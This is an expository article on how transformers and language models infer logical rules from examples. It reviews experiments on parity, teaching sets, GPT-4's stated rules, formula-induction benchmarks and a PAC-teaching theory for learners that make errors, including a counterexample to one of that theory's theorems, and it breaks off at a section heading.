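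Parity functions are probably hard to learn partly because any two different ones agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that has identified all but one of the relevant bits still scores no better than chance. Conjunctions, by contrast, mostly agree with one another, because nearly all of them reject a random input. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers generally did better on classes whose functions agree more, but they leave the cause open. Agreement between functions can't be the full explanation, since weighted votes were almost as unrelated to one another as two-bit parities and the transformer still got 86% of them right.

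### Prompts that begin with a teaching sequence

In the next experiment, every sequence opened with a teaching set for its function and continued with random inputs. There were five kinds of function, including conjunctions and parities of a few bits. On all five, the transformer's accuracy was at or near 100% from the first input after the teaching set. The conjunctions had 8.4 conditions on average, so about ten examples were typically enough to teach one.

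This worked only for models that had trained on teaching sets. A transformer trained on random examples still reached the right answers, but only after seeing more examples, even though the first few had already ruled out every alternative. A transformer trained only on teaching sets did badly on random examples. A third, trained on an even mixture, did nearly as well as possible on both. So even when a teaching set leaves only one possible answer in theory, the learner also needs a method that makes use of it.

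The model could also have reached its high accuracy without eliminating rival rules. The two positive examples agree on exactly the bits that matter, so a model that has learned this pattern can infer the rule from them and ignore the negative examples. In the four-bit case, 1000 and 1101 would be enough to identify "x1 and not x3", although a learner that didn't know how the examples were chosen would still have four candidates. Goldman and Kearns defined teaching sets to exclude private codes of this kind between teacher and learner, but training with one particular teacher can reintroduce them. A shortcut like this would also explain the poor results on random examples, where two positive inputs agree by chance on about half of the irrelevant bits.

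The parity result is informative despite this. The teaching set for a parity points out the relevant bits one at a time, and the transformer then computed their parity correctly for new inputs. Transformers can therefore apply such a rule, and their failure with random examples was probably a failure to find it. (The comparison is between separately trained models.)

### Scoring well by similarity

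The nearest-neighbour method got 82% right on two-bit parity without using a rule, while the transformer was close to chance. When the most similar earlier input differs in one bit, that bit is irrelevant eight times out of ten, so the label is the same.

The teaching set for "x1 and not x3" shows how a questioner could mistake a learner that relies on similarity for one that has learned the rule. Suppose a learner gives each new string the label of whichever of the four examples differs from it in the fewest bits. It will label 9 of the 12 remaining strings correctly and wrongly accept 0101, 0111 and 1111, which are closest to 1101. Those three strings are the useful probe questions because they are the only ones on which the rule and the similarity method disagree. A raw score is also misleading because a learner that rejected every string would get 10 of the 12 right.

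Bhattamishra and colleagues compared three pretrained language models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B) with nearest neighbour. The prompts listed bit strings with their labels, without specifying what kind of function to expect. On conjunctions and majorities of up to seven bits, all three models did at least as well as nearest neighbour, and GPT-4 was still slightly ahead at 15 bits. The models were clearly learning something from the examples, but doing about as well as a method without rules is weak evidence that they had found the rule. A model that had found a conjunction should eventually label every string correctly. The team says it doesn't know what method the models used.

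Their work with GPT-2 gives some reason to suspect similarity. They kept its pretrained weights fixed and trained only new input and output layers, on a task where the correct label was always that of the nearest neighbour, the most similar earlier input. The model learned this almost perfectly. In each run, eight to ten of its attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier positions) drew mainly on that neighbour's label. The same network with random weights did little better than chance, so GPT-2 must have acquired the mechanism from ordinary text.

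*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler form of similarity. The researchers gave small language models four words from a category, such as birds, and examined how the list changed the models' internal representation of the last word. They could predict much of the change by averaging the representations of the four words and reweighting their features, using the same weights for every category. A model that works this way has no list of candidate rules to eliminate. But the categories were familiar, and the method may not extend to an arbitrary logical rule.

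### Learning what "wudsy" means

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared language models with people on a larger range of rules. They took the task and the human data from an experiment by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016). A participant sees a set of one to five objects, each with one of three sizes, three colours and three shapes, and decides which of them are "wudsy". The correct answers then appear and stay visible while the next set comes up. Each list has 25 sets, with about 75 objects in total, and about 22 people worked through it. The models got the same lists, with each object described in words, such as "medium blue rectangle".

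Of the 112 rules, 34 were propositional, meaning they depended only on the object's own features, as in "blue or small". The other 78 needed first-order logic because they also referred to other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object" or "same shape as a yellow object". The objects were random, so they were not guaranteed to rule out every rival rule.

Loo and colleagues tested ten models. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects for some of them.

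| Learner | Propositional rules | First-order rules |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 97% | 78% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-2 (after 14 sets) | 70% | 71% |

Several models did about as well as people, but Loo and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the models had found the same rules, or any logical rule. A model might rely on rough heuristics, or compute a complicated function that happens to sort these objects correctly.

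Memorising labels could also produce high accuracy on the propositional rules. With three sizes, three colours and three shapes, there are only 27 kinds of object. If the lists draw on them evenly, about 91% of the objects in the last quarter are of a kind already shown with its correct label. A learner that remembered those labels and guessed the rest would get about 95% right, more than people did, without learning the rule.

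Memory is less useful for first-order rules, since the same object can be wudsy in one set and not in another, but the scores are still hard to interpret. GPT-2, by far the oldest model in the table, came within three points of GPT-4, though on shorter lists, and "no" was the more common answer in both the human data and the lists. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) report in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* that always saying "no" would be right 56% of the time over all the rules, while people were right 78% of the time.

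### Asking GPT-4 for its rule

In their second experiment, Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state the rule it had inferred before labelling each new set. They used GPT-3.5 to draft Python code for the stated rules, then checked by hand all the code for propositional rules and for a sample of 16 first-order rules. They compared each stated rule with GPT-4's labels, the examples GPT-4 had already seen, and the true rule. For reference, they did the same with a Bayesian model that searches through logical formulas.

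| | GPT-4, propositional | Bayesian model, propositional | GPT-4, first-order | Bayesian model, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels that follow the stated rule | 96% | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Earlier examples the rule gets right | 90% | 96% | 77% | 89% |
| Final rules equivalent to the true rule | 44% | 82% | 0% | 23% |

GPT-4 therefore followed its stated rules closely, but more than half of its final rules were wrong even for the propositional concepts. In the terms of the first section, most of its errors here were inductive. Deductive errors may also have contributed, because the stated propositional rules contradicted a tenth of the examples in the prompt on average. A learner that checked its candidate rules without error would have discarded any rule that contradicted an example.

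Many of the wrong rules read like lists of the objects that had been wudsy so far. For the rule "same color as all other objects of the same shape", GPT-4 proposed blue things, triangles, green circles and yellow rectangles. None of its final rules used first-order logic, but some were good approximations. When the true rule was "the unique object that is a blue circle", GPT-4's rule "small blue circle" gave the correct label for 98% of the examples.

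GPT-4 also failed to state any of the three rules that involve "exclusive or", which is a parity of two features. For "circle or blue, but not both", it answered large green circles and medium yellow circles, which fits 71% of the examples. In the first experiment, where it only had to label objects, its average on the 34 propositional rules was so high that it must have scored at least 85% on these three. Either its labels followed something better than the rule it later stated, or asking for a rule made it worse at the task. Some evidence supports the second explanation: GPT-4's accuracy on propositional rules fell from 99% to 93% when it had to state them.

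Loo and colleagues take the close match between rules and labels as a sign that both come from the same internal representation. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first, so it could have applied what it had written. The match shows that GPT-4 can follow such rules, but not that it was using them before it was asked to write one.

People may not learn the true rule either. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, like GPT-4, may string features together to cover new cases. Lake and colleagues found signs of the opposite in the same human data. They trained a neural network to imitate a Bayesian learner and then adjusted it to match people's answers, which moved it towards simpler rules. For example, when the rule was "the largest blue object in the set", some people also accepted a blue object that wasn't the largest, as if the rule were just "blue". A model can therefore match human accuracy while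 making quite different mistakes.

Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 7B on people's answers, and it then accounted for 85% of the variation in human answers to new lists. A copy fine-tuned on the correct labels was more accurate, at 93%, but accounted for only 58% of that variation. A third copy, fine-tuned on people's answers for only 92 of the 112 rules, matched people on the other 20 about as well as the first copy did. Those 20 rules shared logical parts with the 92. Fine-tuning on people's answers to the 112 rules made almost no difference on rules about majority and minority colours, which none of the 112 involved.

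### Formulas that fit the examples but not new cases

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and newer tests ask them to write the rule as a logical formula, which a computer then applies without error. Each main problem in *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) shows a model several small worlds of objects that have properties and point to one another. Labels mark the objects that belong to an unknown concept, and the model must find one formula that gets every label in every world right. The worlds are chosen somewhat like a teaching set, because each new one must rule out at least one remaining alternative from a pool of about 1,500 formulas. But many formulas outside the pool may still fit all the labels.

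GPT-4o solved none of the 375 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 44% and Grok 4 solved 51%. A common mistake was to replace a condition on all of an object's neighbours with a condition on just one. Models also often fitted the labels with long formulas that treated the worlds case by case. Batzoglou tested the successful formulas on five new worlds per problem. GPT-5.4's formulas got every label right in 93% of the new worlds if they were about as short as the formula used to create the problem, and in 25% if they were longer. The gap remained when he compared different models' solutions to the same problem, which suggests it was not just due to harder problems producing longer formulas.

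Later models fit the given labels more often without a matching gain on new worlds. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave models up to six attempts at 64 hard problems from the same collection. In one condition, the models saw only the original prompt each time. In the other, they also saw their best formula so far and the objects it got wrong, and a program made small repairs between attempts. The table shows how many problems ended with a formula that fit all the given labels, and how many of those formulas were also right about every object in the new worlds.

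| Model | Repeated prompt: fits given labels | Repeated prompt: right on new worlds | With feedback: fits given labels | With feedback: right on new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 30% | 89% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 28% | 81% | 33% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38% | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 16% | 34% | 19% |

Claude Fable 5, which Batzoglou ran only with feedback, fitted the labels in 75% of the problems and was right on the new worlds in 27%. For Grok 4.5, feedback raised the number of problems with a fitting formula from 24 to 33 but lowered the number with a formula that was also right on the new worlds from 16 to 12. A model that corrects a formula one wrong object at a time can end up with a list of exceptions. Length again predicted whether a formula would be right on the new worlds. Every formula no longer than the one behind the problem was right on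 all of them, compared with at most 1.7% of those more than 25 symbols longer.

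## Divisibility tests that measure misapplied rules separately

The studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4 did not determine how many wrong answers came from misapplied rules. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo measured misapplication separately from teaching. They asked GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, whether 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17 divides a given number, and recorded how often it answered incorrectly for each combination of number and divisor. They also tried to convey one of the five divisors to the model using one or two example numbers. The model named the intended divisor at least 98% of the time when given one well-chosen number, but failed between 39% and 100% of the time when given two numbers.

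The experiment is small, and its "teaching" prompts leave the model little to infer. The accompanying theory is more substantial, because it lets a teacher calculate how likely a set of examples is to work on a learner that sometimes misapplies rules. One of its theorems, that under certain conditions extra examples can't hurt, is false.

### An error rate for every check

The theory is built on one kind of step, in which the learner takes a concept c and an example x and judges whether x is in c. Telle and colleagues write c(x) for the correct judgement and ĉ(x) for the judgement the learner makes, which may change from one occasion to the next. Their error function γ is the probability that the two differ:

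γ(c, x) = P(ĉ(x) ≠ c(x)).

If a learner denies that 91 is a multiple of 7 in 6 of 20 attempts, the estimate of γ for that concept and number is 0.3. For the error-free learner of the classical theory, γ is zero for every concept and number.

A concept *seems to fit* a labelled example when the learner's judgement matches the label. This happens with probability 1 − γ(c, x) if the concept fits and γ(c, x) if it doesn't.

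Telle and colleagues compare two learners that use these unreliable checks. The *naive* learner from the first section discards every concept that seems to conflict with any example and picks from the rest. The *prudent* learner keeps every concept, counts how many examples each seems to fit, and picks one with the highest count. It can therefore still pick the right concept after a mistaken check, if the other concepts have lower counts. When several concepts tie for the highest count, Telle and colleagues treat the result as a failure if any of them is unacceptable.

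*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014), which studied how to teach crowdsourcing workers to sort images, already described teaching noisy learners as important in practice and much less understood than teaching error-free ones. With γ, a teacher can measure the noise in advance by asking the learner direct questions.

### Finding the concept or getting the answers right

A teacher might want the learner to end up with the right concept, or might only care that it gives the right answers afterwards. For a perfect learner the first guarantees the second. For a learner that slips, Telle and colleagues define two goals, *identification* and *employment* (teaching for use), each with its own measure of how close a concept c comes to the target c\*. If x is a randomly drawn example, the measures are

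sim(c, c\*) = P(c(x) = c\*(x)) for identification, and

sim_L(c, c\*) = P(ĉ(x) = c\*(x)) for use.

The identification measure compares two concepts directly. The measure for use compares the target with the answers the learner (L in the formula) would give. On an example where c and c\* agree, the learner is right with probability 1 − γ(c, x). Where they disagree, it is right only if it misapplies c, which happens with probability γ(c, x).

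The concept that scores highest for identification may not score highest for use. Suppose the target is again "power of two" on the numbers from 1 to 10, and the learner misjudges 30% of numbers when it applies "power of two" but only 1% when it applies "multiple of 4". The two concepts disagree only about 1 and 2, so "multiple of 4" scores 0.8 for identification, against 1 for the target. For use, "power of two" scores 0.7 and "multiple of 4" scores 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794. A teacher who wants correct answers should therefore prefer that this learner believe "multiple of 4", even though it is the wrong rule.

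This matters for inferring a concept from a model's answers, because teaching for use aims to produce good answers. In this example, a learner that had not understood the target could score higher than one that had, and anyone who treated the score as a measure of understanding would rank the two in the wrong order.

In both versions, the teacher looks for a set S that meets three limits: S has at most k examples, and with probability at least p the learner ends up with a concept whose similarity to the target is at least q. In symbols, if L(S) is the concept the learner picks,

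P(sim(L(S), c\*) ≥ q) ≥ p.

In teaching for use, sim_L replaces sim. The name *PAC teaching* comes from this condition, under which the learner's concept is "probably approximately correct", a phrase from Leslie Valiant's theory of learning from random examples. The teacher can fix any two of k, p and q and optimise the third, giving three tasks for each goal and six in total.

### Counting agreements

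A small calculation in the paper shows how a teacher can use error rates. The paper uses two abstract concepts and two examples, which are replaced here with divisibility rules and numbers. The target is "multiple of 7" and its only rival is "multiple of 5". The teacher can show "25 out" or "91 in", and either would be enough for a perfect learner. Suppose the learner misjudges 25 with probability 0.1 and 91 with probability 0.2, whichever concept it is checking.

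After "91 in", the learner has a 0.8 chance of correctly judging that the target fits the example and a 0.8 chance of correctly judging that the rival conflicts with it. The learner ranks the target strictly above the rival only if both judgments are correct, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The same calculation for "25 out" gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A teacher who ignores errors has no reason to prefer either example, while one who knows γ will choose "25 out".

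If the teacher wants better odds, it can show the prudent learner both examples. The table gives the probability of each number of agreements.

| Examples that seem to fit | Multiple of 7 (target) | Multiple of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The target wins if it has two agreements and the rival has fewer, or if it has one and the rival has none. The probability that it wins is 0.72 × 0.98 + 0.26 × 0.72 = 0.8928.

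The naive learner does worse with both examples than with "25 out" alone, because each new example gives it another chance to discard the target. It keeps the target with probability 0.72 and discards the rival with probability 0.98, so it succeeds with probability 0.71.

Counting helps much less when the teaching set has no examples to spare. In the four-concept class from the first section, "2 in, 6 in" is a smallest teaching set for "even". With this set and a 10% error rate, a naive learner is left with only "even" 66.4% of the time, and a prudent learner ranks "even" strictly first 66.5% of the time. One error on "even" usually ties it with another concept, and the set has no further example to break the tie. A smallest teaching set for an error-free learner is therefore a poor choice for a learner that makes errors, even a prudent one.

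### When an extra example hurts

The improvement from 0.81 to 0.89 suggests that adding examples can't reduce a prudent learner's chance of success. Telle and colleagues present this as their Theorem 1, which assumes that errors are concept-independent (the error rate depends on the example but not on the concept) and that the error rate is always below one half.

Changing one number in their calculation disproves this. If the error rate for 91 is 0.4 instead of 0.2, both conditions still hold, and "25 out" alone still succeeds with probability 0.81. With both examples, the target has two agreements with probability 0.54, one with probability 0.42 and none with probability 0.04. The rival has two with probability 0.04, one with probability 0.42 and none with probability 0.54. The chance of success falls to 0.54 × 0.96 + 0.42 × 0.54 = 0.745.

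This happens because the prudent learner gives every example equal weight, however unreliable its judgement of that example. After "25 out", the target is ahead with probability 0.81 and level with probability 0.18. "91 in" breaks a tie in the target's favour if the learner judges both concepts correctly, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This raises the probability that the target is ahead by 0.18 × 0.36 = 0.065. But if the learner misjudges both, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the rival catches up with a target that was ahead, which lowers that probability by 0.81 × 0.16 = 0.130, twice the gain. At an error rate of 0.2, the gain is 0.115 and the loss only 0.032, which is why the original figures looked encouraging. Above an error rate of about 0.32, the loss exceeds the gain.

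The argument for the theorem starts from the correct premise that, on any correctly labelled example, the target is at least as likely as any other concept to seem to fit. The target's average lead therefore can't shrink, and in the counterexample it grows from 0.8 agreements to 1.0. But the learner picks whichever concept is ahead, and the probability that the target is ahead can fall while its average lead rises.

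An example that doesn't separate the two concepts can also mislead a learner, even one that is equally reliable on everything. Neither 5 nor 7 divides 3, so both concepts fit "3 out", and the example wouldn't affect a perfect learner's choice between them. But a prudent learner that misjudges 10% of numbers may wrongly count it as evidence against the target and not against the rival. The table compares the cases.

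| Examples shown (error rate) | Target ahead | Tie | Rival ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 out (0.1) | 0.810 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| 25 out (0.1), 91 in (0.2) | 0.893 | 0.096 | 0.011 |
| 25 out (0.1), 91 in (0.4) | 0.745 | 0.220 | 0.035 |
| 25 out (0.1), 3 out (0.1) | 0.753 | 0.221 | 0.025 |

The pessimistic treatment of ties doesn't cause the drop in the probability of success. If the learner broke ties by tossing a coin, "25 out" alone would succeed with probability 0.90. Adding "91 in" at the 40% error rate would lower that to 0.855, and adding "3 out" would lower it to 0.864.

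Examples like "3 out" are hard to avoid with more than two concepts, because most examples rule out some rivals and not others. For instance, "2 in" separates "even" from "multiple of 4" but not from "power of two", so if the learner sometimes misapplies its rule, this example adds noise to the comparison between "even" and "power of two".

A narrower version of the theorem does hold. Each additional example raises the chance of success if there are only two concepts, every example distinguishes between them, and the learner has the same error rate, below one half, on every example. At an error rate of 10%, the chance of success is 0.81 with one example, 0.948 with two and 0.984 with three.

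Counting agreements is also an established way to learn from unreliable data, but the guarantees apply to large random samples. The survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes a 1988 result by Angluin and Laird. Suppose each label is wrong with the same probability η, below one half. A hypothesis that is wrong about a fraction R of all examples then disagrees with a fraction η + R(1 − 2η) of the noisy labels on average. Since 1 − 2η is positive, more accurate hypotheses disagree with fewer labels on average, so a learner with enough random examples can safely choose the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements.

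"Enough" can be a large number. The survey's bound on the sample size is

m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where H is the number of hypotheses, ε the error the learner must stay below and δ the permitted chance of failure. In the four-concept class, any two concepts disagree on at least two of the ten numbers, so ε = 0.2 means finding exactly the right one. To do that with 95% confidence, the bound asks for 397 random examples at a noise rate of 10% and 6,344 at 40%. These are cautious figures, and far fewer examples would often do. But nothing in the result promises that two chosen examples are better than one.

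The survey's setting also differs from the prudent learner's in how it treats errors, which matters for "3 out". In Angluin and Laird's model, a wrong label counts against every hypothesis that gives the correct label, so an example on which two hypotheses agree can't favour either. In Telle and colleagues' model, the learner checks each concept separately and can make a mistake on one but not the other.

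The standard remedy for unequal reliability is to give reliable judgements more weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) describes a rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982 for independent voters of known reliability. A voter who is right with probability r gets a weight of log(r / (1 − r)). With natural logarithms, the learner's judgements of 25 would weigh 2.20, and its judgements of 91 at the 40% error rate would weigh 0.41. "91 in" could then break a tie but never overturn a lead, and the chance of success with both examples would be 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.36 = 0.875. Even in the original calculation, weighting would raise the chance from 0.893 to 0.925.

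Weighting doesn't help with "3 out", because the learner is equally accurate on 3 and 25. It also requires the learner to estimate its own error rates, which a language model that has just read two examples can hardly be relied on to do. Leaving out the doubtful example is simpler, and a teacher who has measured γ can calculate whether an example will help.

### Searching for the best set

The calculation scales up to any number of concepts. For each concept, the teacher goes through the examples one at a time and keeps track of how likely each number of agreements is. If t is the probability that the concept seems to fit the next example, then

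P(j agreements now) = P(j − 1 before) × t + P(j before) × (1 − t).

The teacher then sorts the concepts into good ones, which are similar enough to the target, and bad ones. By multiplying the concepts' probabilities together, it obtains the chance that the best of the good concepts has more agreements than every bad one. This takes a number of steps proportional to the number of concepts times the square of the number of examples. (The printed pseudocode has a slip where it computes the chance of no agreements. Followed literally, it would give 0.36 in the two-concept calculation instead of 0.8928.)

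Choosing which sets to try is the slow step. To find the best set of at most k examples, Telle and colleagues try every possible set. For the numbers 1 to 1,000, there are 500,500 sets of one or two, about 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. They prove that any algorithm's running time must grow in this way with k, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Under a similar assumption, finding the smallest set that reaches a given p and q takes exponential time in the number of available examples.

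The proofs work even when γ is zero everywhere, so slips don't cause the difficulty. The classical problem was already difficult, and Shinohara and Miyano had shown it to be NP-complete. The search doesn't depend on Theorem 1, because it considers every set up to the size limit and would return "25 out" alone where adding "91 in" makes things worse.

For larger problems, Telle and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. With *uniqueness*, the teacher looks for examples that few other concepts seem to fit. It averages the probability of seeming to fit over the concepts and picks the examples with the lowest averages. With *homogeneity*, some rival concepts will remain, but the teacher tries to ensure that the learner would still give the right answers if it used one of them. For each example, the teacher takes the concepts that share the target's label and scores how well the learner's use of them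 would match the target elsewhere. The teacher can also add the two scores, with a weight of its choice.

### Five divisors and a small model

The concepts in the experiment were "multiple of k" for k = 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, over the numbers 1 to 1,000. A perfect learner that knew this list would need only one example, which could be any multiple of k that is not a multiple of any of the other four values. There are 135 such numbers for k = 5 and 32 for k = 17.

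To estimate γ, Telle and colleagues asked GPT-5 nano whether k is a divisor of x, 20 times for each pair, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. To teach with one example, they asked which of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 is a divisor of x. To teach with two, they asked which of the five is a divisor of one number but not of another. They ran each teaching set 100 times and measured the total teaching error as the share of runs in which the model gave the wrong divisor.

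With one example, teaching error tended to rise with deductive error, so numbers that the model judged badly in the yes/no questions also tended to make bad teaching examples. With two examples, the link was weaker. The table shows the sets that the uniqueness shortcut picked.

| Target | One number | Teaching error | Two numbers | Teaching error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2% | 35 in, 119 out | 77% |
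| 7 | 14 | 0% | 35 in, 660 out | 64% |
| 11 | 11 | 2% | 55 in, 190 out | 39% |
| 13 | 13 | 0% | 429 in, 374 out | 78% |
| 17 | 34 | 0% | 357 in, 672 out | 100% |

Homogeneity gave similar results. Its single numbers also led to errors of at most 2%, and its pairs led to errors between 39% and 98%.

Telle and colleagues see the single-number results as evidence that a teacher can choose good examples for a model without knowing how the model learns. The results are consistent with that, but a person would also choose 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34 without measuring anything, since each is the divisor or twice the divisor. The measurements would prove useful in a harder case, where the model misjudges the obvious example.

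Two of homogeneity's single-number examples don't fit the general pattern. The paper lists 305 as the example for 11 and 132 as the example for 13, with mean deductive errors of 0.79 and 0.76 but teaching errors of only 0% and 2%. The table seems to be wrong here, because of the five divisors, only 5 divides 305 and only 11 divides 132. If the row for 305 were correct, GPT-5 nano would have answered "11" in all 100 runs when the correct answer was 5. These two rows are therefore no evidence either way about whether teaching can succeed when the model's arithmetic is very poor.

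The paper makes a different slip in using 735 as an example without accounting for its divisibility by both 5 and 7. The question "which of the five divides 735?" therefore has two correct answers. If the intended concept is "multiple of 7" and the model answers "5", the run counts as a teaching failure although the model has made no mistake. A number like this will appear as an outlier, with low deductive error and high teaching error, only because it isn't a teaching set.

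Sampling error adds a little more uncertainty. A model that makes no mistakes in 20 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. The teaching errors are more precise because each is based on 100 runs, so the difference between one number and two is far too large to be chance.

### Why two numbers went so badly

Every pair the shortcuts picked is a valid teaching set. In the pair for 5, the number 35 leaves 5 and 7 as candidates, and 119, which is 7 × 17, removes 7. A perfect learner would never fail, and one that picked among the five divisors at random would fail 80% of the time. GPT-5 nano did only slightly better than guessing, failing 72% of the time on average with the uniqueness pairs and 75% with the homogeneity pairs.

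Slips could account for some of this, because the pairs require more checks, and harder ones. For example, it is harder to see that 17 divides 357 than that 5 divides 35. The mean deductive error for the chosen pairs ranged from 0.18 to 0.50, compared with 0.00 for the single numbers in the table above. Slips on different concepts may also be correlated, although the theory treats them as independent. A model that takes 119 for a prime will wrongly conclude that neither 7 nor 17 divides it.

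Random slips alone can't explain the result for 17. If the model's judgements had been no better than coin tosses, it would still have answered "17" about one time in five, but it never did so in 100 runs with 357 and 672, and did so only twice with 595 and 385. A stable mistake would push it towards other answers in this way. For example, a model that always denied that 17 divides 357, and always judged 672 correctly, would have an average error of 0.5 on the two checks that matter for "17" and would never choose it. A model that guessed on both numbers would have the same average error, but γ would distinguish the two models because it has a separate value for each pair.

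The model may also have understood each number well enough but failed to combine the two. It had to find a divisor of one number, check it against the other and start again if that divisor failed, and the question put the negative condition first. This failure would be neither a misjudged example nor, in the ordinary sense, a wrong guess about a rule. To test for it, a program could do the elimination using the model's own yes/no answers about both numbers. If the program also ended up with the wrong divisor, the model's answers would be wrong, but if it succeeded where the model failed, the model's mistake would be in how it combined them.

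The comparison between one and two numbers does not test Theorem 1, because the pairs don't contain the single numbers that had worked and the wording of the question also changed. To test the theorem, a researcher would have to show the model "34 in" alone, then with a second number, and check whether it answered "17" less often.

### How much the model had to infer

In the experiments with GPT-3 and with "wudsy" objects, the model had to come up with a rule itself. Here, the prompt gave the five divisors and the meaning of the examples. A model asked which of the five divides 34 can apply each rule in turn, which is the same work the yes/no questions required, so it doesn't need to infer anything from 34.

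That makes the correlation with one example less informative than it looks. If GPT-5 nano can't tell whether 17 divides a number, it will do badly whether the question is "does 17 divide it?" or "which of these divides it?" The correlation confirms that the yes/no error rates carry over to a differently worded question, but it can't show how deductive errors affect a search for an unknown rule, because the model didn't have to search for one.

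The two-number prompt comes closer because the model has to eliminate candidates. A harder test would give only "34 in" and ask about 51 or 68, without naming any divisors. "Multiple of 17" would then compete with "even", "multiple of 34", "above 30" and any other rule the model might consider. The low error for 34 depends on a hypothesis class that excludes these alternatives.

The choice of model also limits the result. Telle and colleagues used GPT-5 nano because they needed a model that makes mistakes, and stronger models rarely do with numbers this small. The error rates probably depend as much on how the model was run as on the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the nano version solved 85% of the problems in a 2025 high school mathematics competition (AIME) without tools when it reasoned at length, so it is capable of dividing 357 by 17. Developers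 can set it to answer without extensive reasoning first, and the high error rates suggest that it did little reasoning here. A table of γ therefore applies only to one model with one setting and one way of asking.

Telle and colleagues tested a model version that OpenAI plans to shut down on December 11, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to check this table. OpenAI suggests a newer model as a replacement, but its error rates would have to be measured separately.

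Stronger models still make mistakes on harder arithmetic, at least when they can't use a calculator. *Close enough?* (2026) notes that widely used models have improved and often use a tool for large calculations, then studies how small models get multiplication wrong without one. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025, and found that all three did badly at adding two numbers once the numbers were long enough. Longer numbers could therefore bring back the errors that the divisibility experiment needs.

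The addition errors also bear on whether γ describes models well. The researchers traced most of them (63% for GPT-5 and about 90% for the other two models) to carrying mistakes and misalignment. A carrying mistake is a wrong decision about whether to carry a 1 when two digits add up to 9 or 10. These mistakes looked largely independent, so a model with probability p of making one gets a sum with n such places right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and n = 10, that is about 60%. In misalignment, the model shifts one of the numbers before adding. This often recurred at regular intervals as the numbers got longer, possibly because of how models split numbers into chunks. Carrying mistakes resemble the errors the prudent learner can handle, since a few extra examples will usually outweigh them. Misalignment would affect every example of an affected length in the same way, so more examples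 of that length would not help.

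## Whether models fail at finding a rule or at following it

Error rates like γ measure how often a model misapplies a rule it is given, but not whether misapplication causes most of its wrong answers when it must also find the rule. Three groups of researchers have compared the two steps directly. Two of them concluded, in 2023 and 2024, that language models find rules well but follow them badly. The third concluded the opposite in 2025.

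The groups' results conflict less than their conclusions. The second and third groups both tried telling models the rule, which usually raised accuracy a lot in arithmetic. The remaining dispute is over how to interpret a model that can write a correct program for a rule but can't use that rule in its own answers.

### Running a stated rule as code

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, tested finding a rule separately from following it. They showed GPT-4 some examples, asked it to state the rule, and had a computer program apply that rule to new cases, so any wrong output must come from the rule. They then gave GPT-4 its own rule and asked it to work out the same cases itself.

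They used four kinds of problem. In ACRE, certain objects turn on a light, and the rule lists which ones. In MiniSCAN, made-up words stand for colours or for ways of arranging them, so if "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" means "three times", then "siun mcneilt" means BLUE BLUE BLUE. In List Functions, the rule turns one list of numbers into another, for example by keeping only the first item. In MiniARC, it transforms small grids of colours. GPT-4 wrote the first two kinds of rule in a fixed format. It wrote the other two in English, and a language model translated them into Python.

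GPT-4 proposed five candidate rules, and the program tested each of them on the examples. GPT-4 was then shown where the best candidate had failed and proposed five more, for up to three rounds. The table gives the share of new cases answered correctly.

| Problem | GPT-4 answers directly | Program applies GPT-4's rule | GPT-4 applies its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0% | 82.5% | 77.8% |
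| MiniSCAN | 61.7% | 93.3% | 67.6% |
| List Functions | 65.1% | 71.2% | 65.8% |
| MiniARC | 33.1% | 18.7% | 10.8% |

GPT-4 always did worse than the program with the same rules, and on MiniSCAN the gap was 26 points. Qiu and colleagues also counted how many problems had every new case right, which on MiniSCAN was 85% for the program and 0% for GPT-4. This measure exaggerates the difference, because each MiniSCAN problem has ten new cases, and a model that gets each one right 67.6% of the time, independently, would get all ten right in only 2% of problems. The program's mistakes cluster in the same problems, since it gets all ten cases right whenever the rules are correct.

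Neither asking GPT-4 to reason step by step (65.5%) nor taking the most common of several answers (67.5%) helped on MiniSCAN, so most of these mistakes probably recurred across attempts.

The claim that GPT-4 finds rules well needs more qualification. When it proposed a single rule and got no feedback, the program scored only 51.6% on List Functions, well below GPT-4's direct answers. On MiniARC, direct answers scored higher than the stated rules even after three rounds. GPT-4 was good at proposing candidate rules but relied on the program to pick the right one. When GPT-4 had to check the candidates itself, it scored only 46.3% on MiniSCAN, probably because its mistakes in applying rules also hurt its search for the right one.

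### Adding in an unfamiliar base

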